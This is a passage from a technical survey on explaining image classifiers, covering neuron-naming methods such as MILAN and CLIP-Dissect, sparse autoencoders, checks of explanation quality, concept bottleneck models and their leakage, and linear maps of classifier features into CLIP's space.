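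Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with those written by people, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four classifiers left out of training, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and the same captioner without the correction 0.27 to 0.34. *DeViL* (2023), a translator-based method described in a later section, reports an average of 0.382 on MILANNOTATIONS against 0.362 for MILAN. MILAN did worse on unfamiliar material. It described a neuron that responded to musical instruments and several other things as detecting "noodle dishes", and one that responded to crowds as detecting "athletes".

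An experiment with a spurious cue gives stronger evidence that the descriptions are useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes and printed the class name in the corner of half the training images. On test images with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units chosen by a similar search through all units raised it by less than one point. The descriptions thus helped the researchers find units that affected the classifier's decisions, although most of the lost accuracy was not recovered.

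They also captioned units in networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They found 142 units that responded to faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original pictures. Some seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The networks' accuracy alone would not have revealed that blurring reduced the number of face detectors without eliminating them.

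### CLIP-Dissect: matching responses to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to avoid collecting descriptions. The method needs a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of candidate words, for example the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word, and the method records the average activation of each neuron in the network under study on every image. It then gives each neuron the word whose CLIP scores best match the neuron's activations.

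Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers works poorly, probably because the many images that barely activate the neuron have too much influence. Oikarinen and Weng use a relative of MILAN's score instead:

score(t) = Σᵢ log[1 − mᵢ (1 − p(t | xᵢ))] − log p(t)

Here p(t | xᵢ) is CLIP's probability for word t on image xᵢ, and mᵢ is the assumed probability that the image belongs among the neuron's typical examples. The value of mᵢ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. If the word does not fit the most activating image at all, the score drops by about 6.2. For the hundredth image the drop is about 3.5, so a few misfits need not rule out a good name. The last term penalises words that fit most neurons in the layer.

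The correct names for the neurons in a network's final layer are known, because each neuron corresponds to a class. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of a ResNet-50's final-layer neurons correctly, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity. For hidden neurons, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 random examples on average. The 95% and 65.5% figures measure different things, but they suggest that the final-layer result overstates how well the method works on hidden layers. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection.

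CLIP-Dissect can name a neuron's concept even when no probe image shows that concept. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that includes no birds, it correctly named 22 of 59 neurons that represent bird species. It identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This works because CLIP's ranking of the probe images for "heron" is similar to the neuron's. The correct name depends on CLIP's associations, and a user could not confirm it by looking at the same pictures.

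### Mixed units and sparse autoencoders

Some units respond to things that have little in common. Bau and colleagues found one that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, but Network Dissection reports only the best match for each unit. MILAN's description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues removed neurons from a ResNet-18 and found that removing those whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words lowered accuracy less than removing randomly chosen ones. Units that respond to dissimilar things may therefore be less important on average, but giving one of them a single name is still misleading.

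A common explanation is that a network needs to represent more properties than it has units. Sparse autoencoders address this by rewriting the features with a much larger dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active for any picture. In a standard version, the encoder computes the entries z, and the features are rebuilt from the directions dⱼ and a constant vector a:

z = max(0, E f(x) + e)

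f̂(x) = a + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

loss = |f(x) − f̂(x)|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries at zero. A unit that responds to both horses and dogs can then contribute to two dictionary entries, as long as other units respond differently to the two animals. CRAFT usually factorises the features of one class into a few concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder can cover a whole dataset with thousands of entries.

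When features are taken just before the head, dictionary entry j adds zⱼ × (w(c) · dⱼ) to the logit of class c. The dictionary fails to reproduce the remaining part of the logit, w(c) · (f(x) − f̂(x)), so it can have a low reconstruction error and still miss a direction to which the head gives a large weight.

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models and now also train them on vision models. Thousands of entries are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often show a multimodal model the images with the highest values of zⱼ and ask what they have in common. This is MILAN's approach with a general-purpose model as the captioner. TEXTER, described in a later section, also uses a sparse autoencoder. A cleaner direction is easier to name, but its label still comes from a small selection of images and can be wrong in the same ways as a neuron's label.

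### Starting the factorisation from words

The methods above find directions first and name them later. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps. A language model generates 25 short visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To estimate where each concept appears, the researchers draw a small red circle at each grid position in turn and use CLIP to score how well the marked image matches each phrase. These scores form a matrix S with one row per position and one column per phrase.

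CRAFT would learn both matrices in the factorisation. Akash and colleagues keep S fixed and learn only the directions:

minimise ½ ‖A − S Wᵀ‖² subject to W ≥ 0

The matrix A holds the classifier's features at the same positions. Each column of W has a name from the start. The method uses CLIP's scores only to find the directions. To explain a new picture, it keeps W fixed and computes how much of each concept is present from the classifier's features alone.

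On 500 ImageNet classes, the researchers measured how well adding the most important concepts restored a prediction and how much removing them damaged it. Their method scored 0.973 for adding and 0.902 for removing, where higher is better. CRAFT scored 0.918 and 0.808, and FACE, a factorisation fitted to the classifier's outputs as well as its features, scored 0.952 and 0.939. When the researchers learned S from the data instead of taking it from CLIP, their method's removal score fell to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find directions that matter to the classifier. That holds for their factorisation, but FACE scored higher on removal without using any words, so a method can find such directions without language.

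These scores do not measure whether the names are correct. If someone swapped "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the fitting, both scores would stay the same. If CLIP's map for "whiskers" covers the cat's whole face, the direction may stand for the face. For skin lesions, for example, the maps for phrases such as "fluid filled" marked the rim of the lesion instead of its interior, and the removal score was only 0.418. On a vision transformer, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's entire head.

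The list of phrases also brings back some of the problem that ACE was meant to solve. The list can include context, and the one for basketball contained "crowd in the background" and "player shoes". But a cue that the language model did not list, such as a photographer's watermark, has no column of its own.

### Checking the names

A common check is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the name fits. This check favours names that are too general. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets.

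| Name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual human check corresponds to the first column, where the broader name "animal" scores as well as "pet". In the second column, the narrower names "dog" and "cat" also get a perfect score. Only IoU scores "pet", the right name, above the others.

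Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a name on new images. An image generator draws pictures of it, typically 50, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on ordinary control images. One measure, the AUC, is the share of all pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does, so guessing gives about 0.5. The other is the mean activation difference:

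MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

When final-layer neurons were given their true class names, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and with random names it was below 0.5. On hidden neurons in six networks, CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN's low scores are surprising because its descriptions had matched people's better than the alternatives. Part of the reason may be that an image generator can do little with phrases such as "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues also point out that people had described only the most activating images, so agreement with their descriptions does not show that a description fits the neuron's behaviour in general.

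CoSy can detect a completely wrong name, but it is less suited to detecting one that is too narrow. Suppose the pets neuron responds equally to all pets, and 20 of 1,000 control images show pets. Generated images of dogs activate it more than the other 980 control images do, which gives an AUC of 0.98. Generated images of all kinds of pets get the same score, so the test cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet".

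Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into two tests of the measures. One deletes half of the correct concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. The other adds wrong labels, which imitates a name that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Neither of CoSy's measures did. IoU's success supports Network Dissection's way of scoring names, but passing is only a minimum requirement, and the tests do not check for words missing from the vocabulary. The same tests apply to directions and to sparse autoencoder entries.

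A good measure also needs images that activate the neuron only moderately. MILAN builds its description from 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect relies on the top 100. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that some neurons behave differently at different levels of activation. Suppose the water feature in the invented classifier reaches 5 for open sea and 1 for a blue tarpaulin. The top images would all show the sea, and "sea" would describe them accurately. But the head multiplies the feature by 2 whatever its source, so a tarpaulin behind a bird would still add 2 points to the "waterbird" score.

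## Building the classifier around named concepts

The names in the previous section are guesses about a network that already exists, and they don't affect its decisions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) instead builds the names into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a fixed list of named concepts and then computes the class from those scores alone. If a CBM for knee X-rays predicts severe arthritis, a radiologist can look up its score for "bone spur", correct the score if it is wrong, and see whether the prediction changes. Earlier models used the same idea, but ordinary neural networks had overtaken them in accuracy.

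### From picture to concepts to class

Write g for the part of the model that turns a picture x into concept scores ĉ, and h for the part that turns those scores into a class ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = h(ĉ)

Usually g is an encoder whose last layer has one output per concept, and h is a linear layer or a small network. Training requires a class label y and concept labels c for every picture. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and h learns to predict the class from the true labels. In sequential training, h learns from g's predictions instead, so it can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

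loss = L(h(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L measures prediction error. A small λ favours class accuracy over concept accuracy, and with λ = 0 the model is an ordinary classifier.

The invented classifier is easy to rewrite this way. Suppose that its encoder delivers the mixtures r₁ and r₂ from the previous section instead of separate features for shape and water. A concept layer can undo the mixing:

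shape = (r₁ − r₂) / √2

water = (r₁ + r₂) / √2

The final layer multiplies each concept score by its weight, and the products are the concepts' contributions to the "waterbird" logit. For the duck on the pond, they are:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Branches | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the duck on dry sand, water contributes 0, although TCAV's sensitivity to water was 2. If the "water" is really a blue tarpaulin, a user can set the water score to 0, which lowers the "waterbird" logit from 3 to 1. If the "landbird" logit is 2, the answer changes from "waterbird" to "landbird".

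### Results on birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues graded arthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had already assessed, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The concept bottleneck models (CBMs) had a root mean square error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The sequential CBM needed only a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

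On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck lowered accuracy. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test pictures, the joint CBM 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. The results on the two datasets probably differ because radiologists use the ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, whereas 112 attributes may not be enough to tell 200 species apart.

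The CBMs predicted the bird attributes with an error of about 3%, compared with 9% for linear separators trained on an ordinary network's features. This supports teaching a network the concepts from the start if one knows which concepts matter. However, the researchers had cleaned the bird labels by majority vote, so every crow was labelled as having black wings if most crows were. A network could therefore recognise the species first and infer the wing colour from it.

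Koh and colleagues also tested the models on birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background in training, and the researchers reassigned these backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, against 48% to 50% for the CBMs. The researchers attribute the advantage to the fact that several species share each attribute, so it appears against several backgrounds during training. But the CBMs' error in predicting the attributes was about 7%, twice as high as on the original photographs, which suggests that the concept scores also depended on the background to some extent.

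### Correcting a concept by hand

To imitate an expert working with the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on birds, where related attributes such as all wing colours were corrected as a group, but a large improvement required correcting several groups. These results are optimistic because real experts can misjudge a concept.

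Corrections don't always help. In a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections were also less effective when h was a linear layer instead of a small network, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. The researchers could not explain this. Good concept predictions therefore don't guarantee that a correction will have the intended effect.

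Correcting a concept score also shows only how the model's prediction changes. Suppose that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Lowering the "swelling" score may lower the predicted arthritis grade, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### Replacing the concept labels

Few datasets have concept labels for every picture. In 2022 and 2023, researchers replaced these labels with concept activation vectors (CAVs), CLIP scores and lists of concepts written by language models. Newer methods are more accurate than these early models but still use many of the same steps.

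Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted classifiers that were already trained. They kept the encoder f frozen and made a CAV vⱼ for each concept from 50 pairs of pictures, which could come from another dataset. The concept's score is

ĉⱼ = f(x) · vⱼ / |vⱼ|²

A new linear layer then learns to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero. If the image encoder comes from CLIP, CLIP's text encoder can supply the vector for a phrase such as "stripes", so no example pictures are needed.

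On CIFAR-100, this post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% accuracy with 170 concepts learned from pictures and 60.0% with 527 phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The original classifier reached 70.1%. On one set of skin lesions, eight medical concepts were almost enough to match the original, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.963, but on another the AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. To recover the lost accuracy, the researchers added a term r that uses the features directly:

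logit = h(ĉ) + r(f(x))

This hybrid reached 68.0% on CIFAR-100 with the picture-based concepts. But its decisions no longer depend on the concepts alone, so the concept contributions may not fully explain them.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to edit post-hoc CBMs trained on pictures with a spurious cue. In one case, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that seemed out of place, taking 34 seconds per model on average. Accuracy on pictures of that class without the cue rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on pictures without the cue gave 82.4%. The participants did not know which cue each model had learned, so the result is good evidence that people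 can use the weights of named concepts to improve a classifier.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) automated the whole process. GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. CLIP scores every training picture against the remaining concepts, and a new layer on the frozen encoder learns to reproduce these scores. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class. This method produced the first concept bottleneck model to perform well on ImageNet. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used a similar filter for chest X-rays. The filter discards concepts that are longer than 50 characters, have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a class name or another concept, or have a similarity below 0.2 with every training picture.

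LaBo (2023) also starts with GPT-3, which writes factual sentences about each class (*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2024). According to *DCBM* (2024), LaBo then selects phrases that distinguish the classes well and overlap little. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that LaBo with a large CLIP encoder reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet, practically the same as a linear classifier on the same encoder. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the linear classifier 87.4%.

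Menon and Vondrick used GPT-3 to write class descriptions that CLIP can use without further training. On ImageNet, using these descriptions instead of the class names alone raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% for a small CLIP model and from 73.0% to 76.2% for the largest one tested. The descriptions also helped CLIP recognize Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP was trained. All the Wordle pictures in the test were among the ten images that best matched the game's descriptions, but none were among the ten that best matched its name.

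Users can also edit the descriptions. GPT-3 had described weddings as having a groom in a tuxedo, and adding garments such as dashikis and kimonos improved recognition of weddings from other cultures. Some of GPT-3's descriptions, such as the taste of jackfruit, were useless for classifying images. For the scooter "Vespa", it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian.

Menon and Vondrick include the class name in each description, so a high score for a lion's golden fur may come from the word "lion" rather than from the fur. The descriptions are therefore less reliable as explanations than their separate scores suggest.

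### Extracting the concepts from the encoder

A concept list that a language model writes from class names alone may include concepts that the pictures don't show or the encoder doesn't detect. For a dataset of skin lesions, such lists included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports these examples and proposes a method that takes the concepts from the trained classifier instead.

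Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each dictionary entry based on ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. It then marks whether the concept is present in each of about 1,000 pictures, arranged in grids of 25. A new layer on the frozen encoder learns to predict these marks, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class. A name is only a hypothesis about an autoencoder entry, so De Santis and colleagues train the new layer on the marked pictures to try to make the concept scores match the names, instead of using the entries directly. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

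A sum of hundreds of small contributions would explain little, so the researchers count how many concepts are needed, on average, to cover 95% of the contributions to a class, ignoring their signs. For the duck on the pond, the contributions are 1, 2 and 0, so the count is 2. With an average count of 5, the method reached these accuracies:

| Dataset | Original classifier | De Santis and colleagues | Label-free CBM |
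|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The model uses an average of five concepts for each prediction, and the remaining concepts can still contribute up to 5%, although a news item from Engineers Ireland describes it as using only five. The explanations are still short enough to check. In one error, the model classified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this score to zero corrected the classification.

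Gong and colleagues' method, PCBM-ReD, published in January 2026, also uses a sparse autoencoder, but mainly with CLIP's encoder. A multimodal model describes the 20 pictures that most activate each entry, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate phrases and rates them. The method then selects phrases whose CLIP text vectors tⱼ can together rebuild the image features:

f(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ tⱼ

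The amounts aⱼ are the concept scores. The method discards whatever the sum doesn't reproduce and trains a linear layer on the sum, so phrase j contributes aⱼ × (w(c) · tⱼ) to the logit of class c. Gong and colleagues report the following accuracies for models that all use the same small CLIP encoder. Their figures for post-hoc CBMs differ somewhat from those in the original post-hoc CBM paper.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
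|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 84.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

PCBM-ReD loses almost no accuracy, but it may use many concepts. In the main experiments, the search for the best number of phrases per picture starts at 650. The large CLIP encoder used there outputs a vector of 768 features, and 650 independent directions can rebuild most of any such vector, whatever concepts they are named after. In a separate test, accuracy levelled off at about 300 concepts.

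In a survey, 39 volunteers saw the top concepts for correctly classified pictures. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the concepts were visible features, described the picture, and had a clear causal link to the class. PCBM-ReD received higher ratings overall than both LaBo and a version of PCBM-ReD without the language model's rating step. It did worse than LaBo on food, probably because the multimodal model had trouble describing a dish without naming it. One explanation in the survey's sample questions, for a foxglove, was "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which is not visible in a photograph.

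The ratings show that the concepts seem sensible to people, but volunteers could not tell whether the classifier relied on them. The rating step may even hide spurious cues, because the language model is instructed to avoid background features. If a classifier recognised waterbirds by the water, this step would probably remove "water" from the list.

### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

A CBM normally has a fixed list of classes, while CLIP can classify pictures into any classes that a user names. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, published in March, added a concept layer that keeps this ability. Their method, EZPC, learns one direction aⱼ for each concept and applies it to both the image vector v and the class name's text vector t:

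score(v, t) = Σⱼ (v · aⱼ) × (t · aⱼ)

Each term is one concept's contribution, which is large when the picture and the class name both match the concept. Training starts from the concepts' text vectors. One part of the loss keeps the directions close to these vectors, and the other keeps the results close to CLIP's.

On four of five datasets, EZPC was within about one percentage point of CLIP on the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for the classes used to train the directions and one for new classes. On the full ImageNet, EZPC's harmonic mean was 48.1%, compared with 53.0% for CLIP. The contributions add up exactly to EZPC's score, but they explain CLIP's own decision only to the extent that the two models agree.

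The concepts do not always describe the picture. For photographs of the sea, the top concepts included "a hammock", which was not visible, and for the bird "cardinal" they included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Giving more weight to agreement with CLIP raised accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 68.2% to 69.2%, but it also brought more unrelated concepts into the explanations.

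### A bottleneck of free text

The bottleneck can also be text the model writes itself. In *Seeing in Words*, Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) built such a classifier from the captioning model BLIP. They trained only a linear layer that predicts the class and a short sequence of input vectors that steers BLIP's language model. At test time, the linear layer receives only the average of the vectors for the words BLIP produces. This classifier reached 67.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.8% when the linear layer used BLIP's ordinary captions.

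However, the text was barely readable. For a picture labelled "lab coat", BLIP's ordinary caption mentioned three people standing together in a lab, while the trained bottleneck produced "three fish oyster aquarium aquarium oyster oyster oyster". Training rewards the correct class whether or not words keep their usual meanings, so even a classifier that sees only words can use them as a code. A penalty for similar words raised accuracy to 68.9%. Rewarding text to which the language model assigned high probability lowered accuracy to 64.0%, and a ban on repeated words lowered it to 62.1%.

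### Leakage through the concept scores

Concept scores can also carry information about the class through the concept layer that is not in the concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines this as leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to concepts that do not fully determine the class, which is usual in practice.

Suppose the invented classifier's bottleneck contains shape and branches but not water. Joint training could make the branches score 0.9 over water and 0.6 over land. Both scores count as "present", so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate. If branches have a weight of 10, the picture with water gets 3 extra points, and the explanation attributes them to the branches. A user who sees branches over land and confirms them by setting the score to 1 adds 4 points to "waterbird". Something similar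 could explain why corrections made one of Koh and colleagues' joint models worse.

One remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class, which removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 in the example. Leakage can remain even with rounded scores, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to remove it by teaching the model concepts arranged in a hierarchy. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty to the training loss and uses a more flexible class predictor. It reports a better balance of class accuracy, concept accuracy and leakage than earlier methods.

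*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also describes two tests for leakage. In one, the researchers shuffle the concepts and retrain the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. In the other, they replace the model's concept predictions with the true values, which should not lower accuracy. Their model showed no sign of leakage in either test.

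*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is benign, especially in models whose concepts come from automated pipelines. It argues that a model should keep all the information it needs for the task, as long as users can still change one concept without disturbing the rest. This is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to control an accurate classifier, but leaked information is still a problem for someone who wants a description in words, because it affects the decision without having a name.

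### Random words as concepts

A bottleneck with enough entries can work well even when their names mean nothing. Suppose someone gives the names "teapot" and "violin" to the mixtures r₁ and r₂ from the invented classifier. The final layer can still undo the mixing and give every picture the same logit as before.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the features vary in only m independent directions and the original head is linear, m or more random directions are almost always enough to recover the features and reproduce every decision. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, post-hoc and label-free CBMs performed only slightly better than the same number of random directions. High class accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the concept names are right.

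Limiting the number of concepts per decision makes it harder to recover the features. De Santis and colleagues tested this on birds by replacing the concept names with random words and having the pictures labelled accordingly. When three to five concepts covered 95% of a decision, their model was more accurate with real concepts than with random words. With ten or more, the difference largely disappeared. Even under the tighter limit, models with random words did much better than chance, so the limit reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

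How the pictures are labelled also matters. VLG-CBM, a 2024 method, uses an object detector to look for each concept, but only in pictures of the classes assigned to that concept. De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM nearly matched the original classifier's accuracy on birds when its concepts were random words, even when one or two concepts accounted for 95% of each decision. If "teapot" is marked only in pictures of cardinals, the concept layer learns to detect cardinals. When the researchers searched for every concept in all pictures, accuracy dropped considerably for both random and real concepts.

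### Whether a bottleneck labelled by CLIP explains the classifier

In a label-free CBM, the concept scores are trained to match CLIP's, so they may reproduce CLIP's errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this on Elements, the dataset of computer-drawn shapes with known concepts that Nicolson and colleagues used for TCAV. A label-free CBM with CLIP's labels classified 99% of the pictures correctly, but its concept predictions were only 56% accurate. When the researchers replaced its final layer with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, class accuracy fell to 54%, because the trained layer had been compensating for the wrong concepts.

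They then used the true labels but changed 25% of them at random. Concept accuracy was 98%, and the correct rule also gave 98%. Random errors cancel out over many pictures, but systematic ones do not, such as labelling every picture of water "boat". For the common loss functions they considered, wrong labels do no harm if

average over pictures of (CLIP's label − true label) × f(x) = 0

which means that the errors are unrelated to the features. The errors in CLIP's labels were related to them. Coloured shapes are unlike most of the photographs CLIP was trained on, so its labels may be better for ordinary pictures. But hand-picked example pictures can fail too. When the researchers made CAVs from pictures that looked very different from the test pictures, concept accuracy was 77%. Class accuracy was 100% with the trained final layer and 21% with the correct rule.

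Even with correct concept labels, post-hoc and label-free CBMs can misdescribe the original classifier, because they replace its head with a new one. If shape alone is almost always sufficient, a new sparse layer trained on the invented classifier's features might give water a weight of 0 instead of 2. The explanations would then omit water, which is correct for the new classifier but not for the original.

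One answer is to use the CBM in place of the original classifier. In De Santis and colleagues' tests, this reduced accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points when each decision used an average of five concepts. Another is to avoid CLIP's labels, as De Santis and colleagues do. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) also avoids them, with a different method. The next section describes that method and Text-To-Concept, which can also turn a classifier into a CBM.

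De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that in every CBM, people can read the final layer, but the computation from the picture to the concept scores is as opaque as in any other network. For example, in a CBM trained on Waterbirds, the score for "webbed feet" might depend on the water, even though the explanation would list "webbed feet".

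## Mapping a classifier's features into a space shared with text

Most of the bottlenecks in the previous section need a new concept layer for every list of concepts. A map from the classifier's features into a space shared with text needs training only once, and a user can then compare any picture's features with any phrase. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues found in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) that a very simple map into CLIP's space is enough, even for networks trained without any text.

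### One linear map into CLIP's space

Moayeri and colleagues argue that different vision models store similar information about a picture, even when their designs and training methods differ. If so, a map between their feature spaces only has to recombine and shift the features. With f(x) for the classifier's features and e(x) for CLIP's image vector, the alignment map is

A(f(x)) = W f(x) + b

The matrix W and the constant vector b are the ones that minimise the average squared error over N training images:

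(1/N) Σₓ |W f(x) + b − e(x)|²

This is ordinary linear regression and needs no labels or captions. The researchers chose a linear map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the features. To score a phrase, they put it into templates such as "a photo of the large …", average the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces, and compute the cosine similarity between the result and A(f(x)).

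They used two measures of how well a map from one model to another works. R² is the share of the variation in the target model's features that the map predicts:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target feature)

The other measure applies the target model's own classification head to the mapped features:

retained accuracy = (accuracy with mapped features) / (accuracy of the target model)

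For many pairs of models, R² was above 0.6, and maps into CLIP's space retained much of CLIP's accuracy. Maps from CLIP to other models did worse, probably because CLIP's feature vectors have fewer dimensions than those of most classifiers. In tests with another target model, a fifth of the ImageNet training images were enough to fit the map. Images from about a third of the classes were also enough, so the map works for classes it was not fitted on. But retained accuracy only measures how well a map preserves the information that separates ImageNet's classes, and an R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained.

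### What the mapped features can recognise

To test the map on new categories, Moayeri and colleagues used networks with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet. They classified pictures by comparing the mapped features with the category names, as CLIP does. On a task with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. This is good evidence that the features already separated these categories, because a linear map can do little to separate them itself.

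Most networks read digits barely better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that a network trained on ImageNet has little reason to learn what distinguishes one digit from another. Most networks did better than CLIP on colours, but this test had only 11 pictures, each a patch of a single colour.

The researchers also built a concept bottleneck model for RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures with ten classes and 28 labelled attributes. For concept scores, they used the similarities between a ResNet-50's mapped features and the 28 attribute names, and they trained only a linear layer on top. The model reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attributes.

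The concept scores were much less accurate than this suggests, predicting the attributes with an average AUC of 0.8. Scores for parts of objects were the most reliable and scores for colours the least. When imperfect scores classify almost as well as perfect labels, leakage is a likely reason. The concepts' contributions can still help find errors. In one case, the model mistook a truck under a blue sky for a ship, and "blue" was the concept that most strongly favoured "ship" over "truck".

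The map can also describe how two collections of pictures differ. ObjectNet is a set of photographs taken in people's homes, and classifiers trained on ImageNet do poorly on it. Moayeri and colleagues computed the similarity between "indoors" and a ResNet-50's mapped features for every picture in both collections. The whole distribution of similarities was clearly higher for ObjectNet, and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Someone whose classifier starts to fail in a new setting could check a list of concepts this way to see which have shifted. A shift doesn't show that the concept caused the errors, since the collections may differ in other ways too.

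### What a high score for a phrase means

A phrase can score highly even if the classifier has no feature for it. Suppose CLIP's vectors have an entry for boats, while the invented classifier has only shape, water and branches. Boats appear in 30% of the training pictures with water and in none of the others. The regression then predicts

boat = 0.3 × water

which is the best it can do. A picture of an empty lake gets a boat score of 0.3, and a picture of a field gets 0. The user might conclude that the classifier detects boats, although it detects only water.

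The score also doesn't depend on whether the decision uses the concept. The branches feature is mapped into CLIP's space as accurately as the water feature, even though branches have no weight in the "waterbird" logit. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) examined the five phrases that Text-To-Concept ranked highest for each picture. Depending on the classifier, 43% to 56% of these phrases corresponded to directions that lower the logit of the class being explained.

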